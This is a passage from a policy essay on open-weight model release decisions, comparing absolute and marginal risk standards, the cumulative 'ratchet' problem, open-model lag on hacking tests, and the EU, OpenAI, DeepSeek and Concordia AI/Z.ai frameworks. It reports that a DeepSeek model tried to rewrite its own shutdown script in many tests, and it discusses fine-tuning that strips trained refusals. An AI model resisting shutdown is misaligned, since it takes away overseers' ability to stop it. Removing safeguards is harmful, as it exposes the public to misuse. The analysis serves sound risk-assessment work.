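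The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. In the invented laboratory test, the fine-tuned copy scored 54%. If the developer's threshold is 50%, the absolute standard rules out publishing the weights. But if people can already download another model that scores 53% after the same fine-tuning, the release adds one point, so the marginal standard allows it.

### The case for each standard

The best argument for the marginal standard is that withholding a model protects people only if it changes what attackers can do. When an equally capable model is already available, withholding a new one deprives researchers and companies of it and stops almost no attacks. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The difference between two models is also easier to measure than the skill of either one. If a test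 overstates both models' practical skill by 10 points, the difference between them is still correct. This works only when the tester tries equally hard with both models, but OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and not its rivals.

The best argument for an absolute threshold is that harm depends on what an attacker can do, not on which release made it possible. A threshold set in advance also doesn't change when a careless competitor publishes something dangerous. But someone has to justify the number, and outsiders can't check a threshold they haven't seen, which was METR's complaint about OpenAI's biology thresholds.

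OpenAI used both standards for gpt-oss, while Thinking Machines judged Inkling mainly by marginal risk. Thinking Machines adds that being less dangerous than the most dangerous existing models isn't enough. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

Price matters in the same way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as the closed Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Scores alone would not show that an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times as often for the same money.

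The estimated marginal risk also depends on which models count as already available. Attackers can't use a closed model's abilities as freely as those of a model they can download. A developer that counts closed models could publish the weights of a model several months ahead of every other open model and still report no marginal risk. Open models are therefore the better baseline for misuse, unless attackers can easily bypass the closed models' safeguards.

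### The ratchet problem

Marginal comparisons have a flaw that appears only over a series of releases. Suppose a worst-case score of 50% on some test would be dangerous, and the best open model scores 30% after malicious fine-tuning. Suppose also that every developer publishes a model only if its worst-case score is less than 5 points above the best open model's.

| Release | Worst-case score | Above the best open model at the time | Above the starting point |
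|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | | |
| A | 34% | 4 points | 4 points |
| B | 38% | 4 points | 8 points |
| C | 42% | 4 points | 12 points |
| D | 46% | 4 points | 16 points |
| E | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release complies with the rule, but the fifth reaches the dangerous level, after ten months if there is a new release every two months. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the comparison point only moves up.

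A rule against releasing models with any measurable increase in capability might not prevent small increases from adding up across releases. On a test with 200 questions and scores near 40%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 percentage points. If five developers in turn each released a model slightly more capable than the last, each could truthfully report that its model was not significantly better than the previous one.

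One remedy is to measure every release from a fixed point. If developers had agreed to stay within 10 points of the original 30%, release C would have failed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework takes a similar approach in biology. It compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so later AI releases don't raise the baseline. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound, and advise developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

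A fixed limit on cumulative risk works well only if most leading developers adopt it or a regulator enforces it. If the developer of C withholds its model and a rival publishes an equal one a month later, withholding it delays the risk by only a month. Any developer can use this argument to justify its own release, and if they all do, their releases will together bring the cumulative risk to 50%.

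### How fast the comparison point moves

Measurements from 2026 show how closely open models follow closed ones. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a smaller set of simulated network attacks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The research group Epoch AI tracks hacking ability in *Open-weight models* and general ability in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

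| Tester and test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the lag had shrunk by mid-2026. Epoch's October figure doesn't show that it has grown again, because Epoch used different tests on a newer model, GLM-5.3, and CAISI put that model's lag at about four months. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it had fewer simulations.

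All these figures describe models that the testers did not fine-tune. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An expertly modified open model could have a shorter lag.

A developer can use the lag between closed and open models to forecast its own baseline, but the forecast is less certain just after closed models make a large jump. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the jumps it had seen from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, though GLM-5.3 soon came close to matching Mythos Preview's.

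An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date within weeks. An imaginary open model that scores 45% on ExploitBench, the test of writing browser exploits, would have been about 21 points ahead of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. By September, after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, the same model would have been about 9 points behind the best open model. The marginal standard would probably have blocked its release in July and allowed it in September.

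Absolute estimates of how dangerous a model could become also go out of date. They usually become too low because attackers' methods and tools keep improving, whereas estimates of how much the model would add to existing open models tend to become too high when a release is delayed. The developer should date both estimates and repeat them shortly before publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, agent abilities or method of release. The method of release matters because an estimate for a hosted model doesn't cover what people could do with its weights. A rival's release or a new fine-tuning method can invalidate an estimate just as easily, but neither would prompt a new test under this list, which covers only changes by the developer.

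### What rules and frameworks require

Four current documents cover testing before release, and they differ most on fine-tuning. One is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The others are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, and the joint framework by Tse and colleagues from November 2026.

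| Document | Fine-tuning tests | Who tests | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Listed as one way to draw out abilities | Provider, normally with outside evaluators | Whoever could misuse the model in the scenario under study |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Expected if OpenAI will release the weights | OpenAI | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model, at the high end of expected skill |
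| DeepSeek policy | None reported | DeepSeek staff independent of the release team | No skill level or budget reported |
| Tse and colleagues | A necessary step | Developer, with full-access audits | A well-resourced actor comparable to the developer |

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign the Code must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. The Code mentions fine-tuning, better prompts, better tools and more computing during the test as ways to do this. It doesn't require fine-tuning for every model, but a company that plans to publish weights could hardly match an attacker who fine-tunes unless it fine-tunes the model too.

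Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 hours on H100 processors, or $1.4 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Removing refusals or restoring filtered knowledge usually costs far less, so the rule doesn't cover most of the fine-tuning that worries developers. It could apply to a company that retrains a model extensively, such as the biology start-up that METR had in mind, but even that company could make large changes without exceeding the limit.

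Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best tools it has. It also matches the test to the access outsiders will get, so it fine-tunes the model if it plans to publish the weights. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before deployment. Since attackers can remove safeguards from open weights, OpenAI would find it very hard to justify publishing the weights of a model that reached High.

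The framework also has a marginal-risk exception, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall level of risk had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions slow the lowering of safety standards, but a competitor's decision can still lead OpenAI to lower its own.

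**DeepSeek.** DeepSeek combines the two standards in three tiers, which it applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the fuller Chinese account by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describe the conditions:

- **L1** models are weaker than the strongest open model in that area. DeepSeek can publish them after its ordinary assessment.
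- **L2** models match or beat the strongest open model but remain below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare them with its red lines (outcomes it considers unacceptable), apply safeguards, consider a staged release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek cannot publish their weights unless its analysis documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

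This design limits the ratchet, because any model that would raise the comparison point must be analyzed against red lines that don't move with that point. 程 adds that DeepSeek must record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution. L1 is weak because, if another developer publishes a model that has already crossed a red line, DeepSeek could release anything slightly weaker under its ordinary procedure.

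DeepSeek also tests every open-weight candidate without the filters that surround its hosted service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. But removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a test like this would have recorded gpt-oss's original score of zero on biological threats and missed the ability its refusals hid.

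ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore have trouble checking its decisions. It's also unclear how committed DeepSeek is to the document. It had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report.

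**Concordia AI and Z.AI.** The joint framework sets the most demanding test. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, and to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones. They sort releases into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk must be broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
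- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- In the red zone, it suspends the release.

The zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could withstand an attack, so the same model might be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. That is sensible in principle, but it gives a developer who wants to release a model a lot of room to argue that it is acceptable. The framework is voluntary, so developers can choose not to run the fine-tuning tests it calls for.

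### Releasing in stages or withholding the weights

A developer that isn't confident in its estimate can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a hosted model for selected users, then offering monitored public access, hosted fine-tuning and, if the evidence supports it, the weights. Security teams could use the early access to repair their systems, which they may otherwise have little time to do. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit.

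Hosted fine-tuning can also improve the estimate, as Casper and colleagues suggest. But the most skilled attackers have good reason to wait for the weights rather than reveal their methods on a monitored service, so a trial period without incidents is better evidence about typical users than about the worst case.

Critics of staging also have practical objections. The developer has to choose who gets early access, and large companies are easier to vet than a volunteer maintaining an important piece of software. Every additional user could also misuse the model. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should allow or stop a model's move to the next stage. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, but its two-week delay was too short for most organisations to find and fix their own flaws.

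The case for withholding weights is that publication is permanent, and a developer that waits can still publish later. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. If the developer of a leading closed model published its weights today, that gap would disappear immediately. Thinking Machines adds that a model too risky to publish now may become acceptable as defences improve.

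Defenders of open weights reply that delaying a release also delays its benefits, which go well beyond saving money. Hospitals and government offices can run an open model without sending data to another company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model they depend on. People can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run them on their own systems during an attack, and the winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Open weights also prevent a few companies from controlling who may study and improve AI.

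Safety research also benefits from open weights. AISI needs access to weights for some of its work, and Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are by studying open models. Much of this research could wait a few months for weights or use an older model. Defenders against cyberattacks have a stronger case for getting current models, because attackers won't limit themselves to old ones.

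Governments could also decide whether a model's weights are released. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But Beijing's failure to block these releases is weak evidence that officials carefully judged the risks, especially for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released without results from hacking tests.

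Alibaba and Tencent are trying to avoid choosing between publishing and withholding their advanced models. 观察者网 reports that both companies plan to reduce the models' hacking ability to make open release safer. Whether this works depends on the method. Training that only suppresses a skill usually takes little compute to reverse, and hacking draws on general programming ability that the companies will want to keep. They would need to fine-tune the weakened models on hacking tasks before release to find out how much of the hacking ability comes back.
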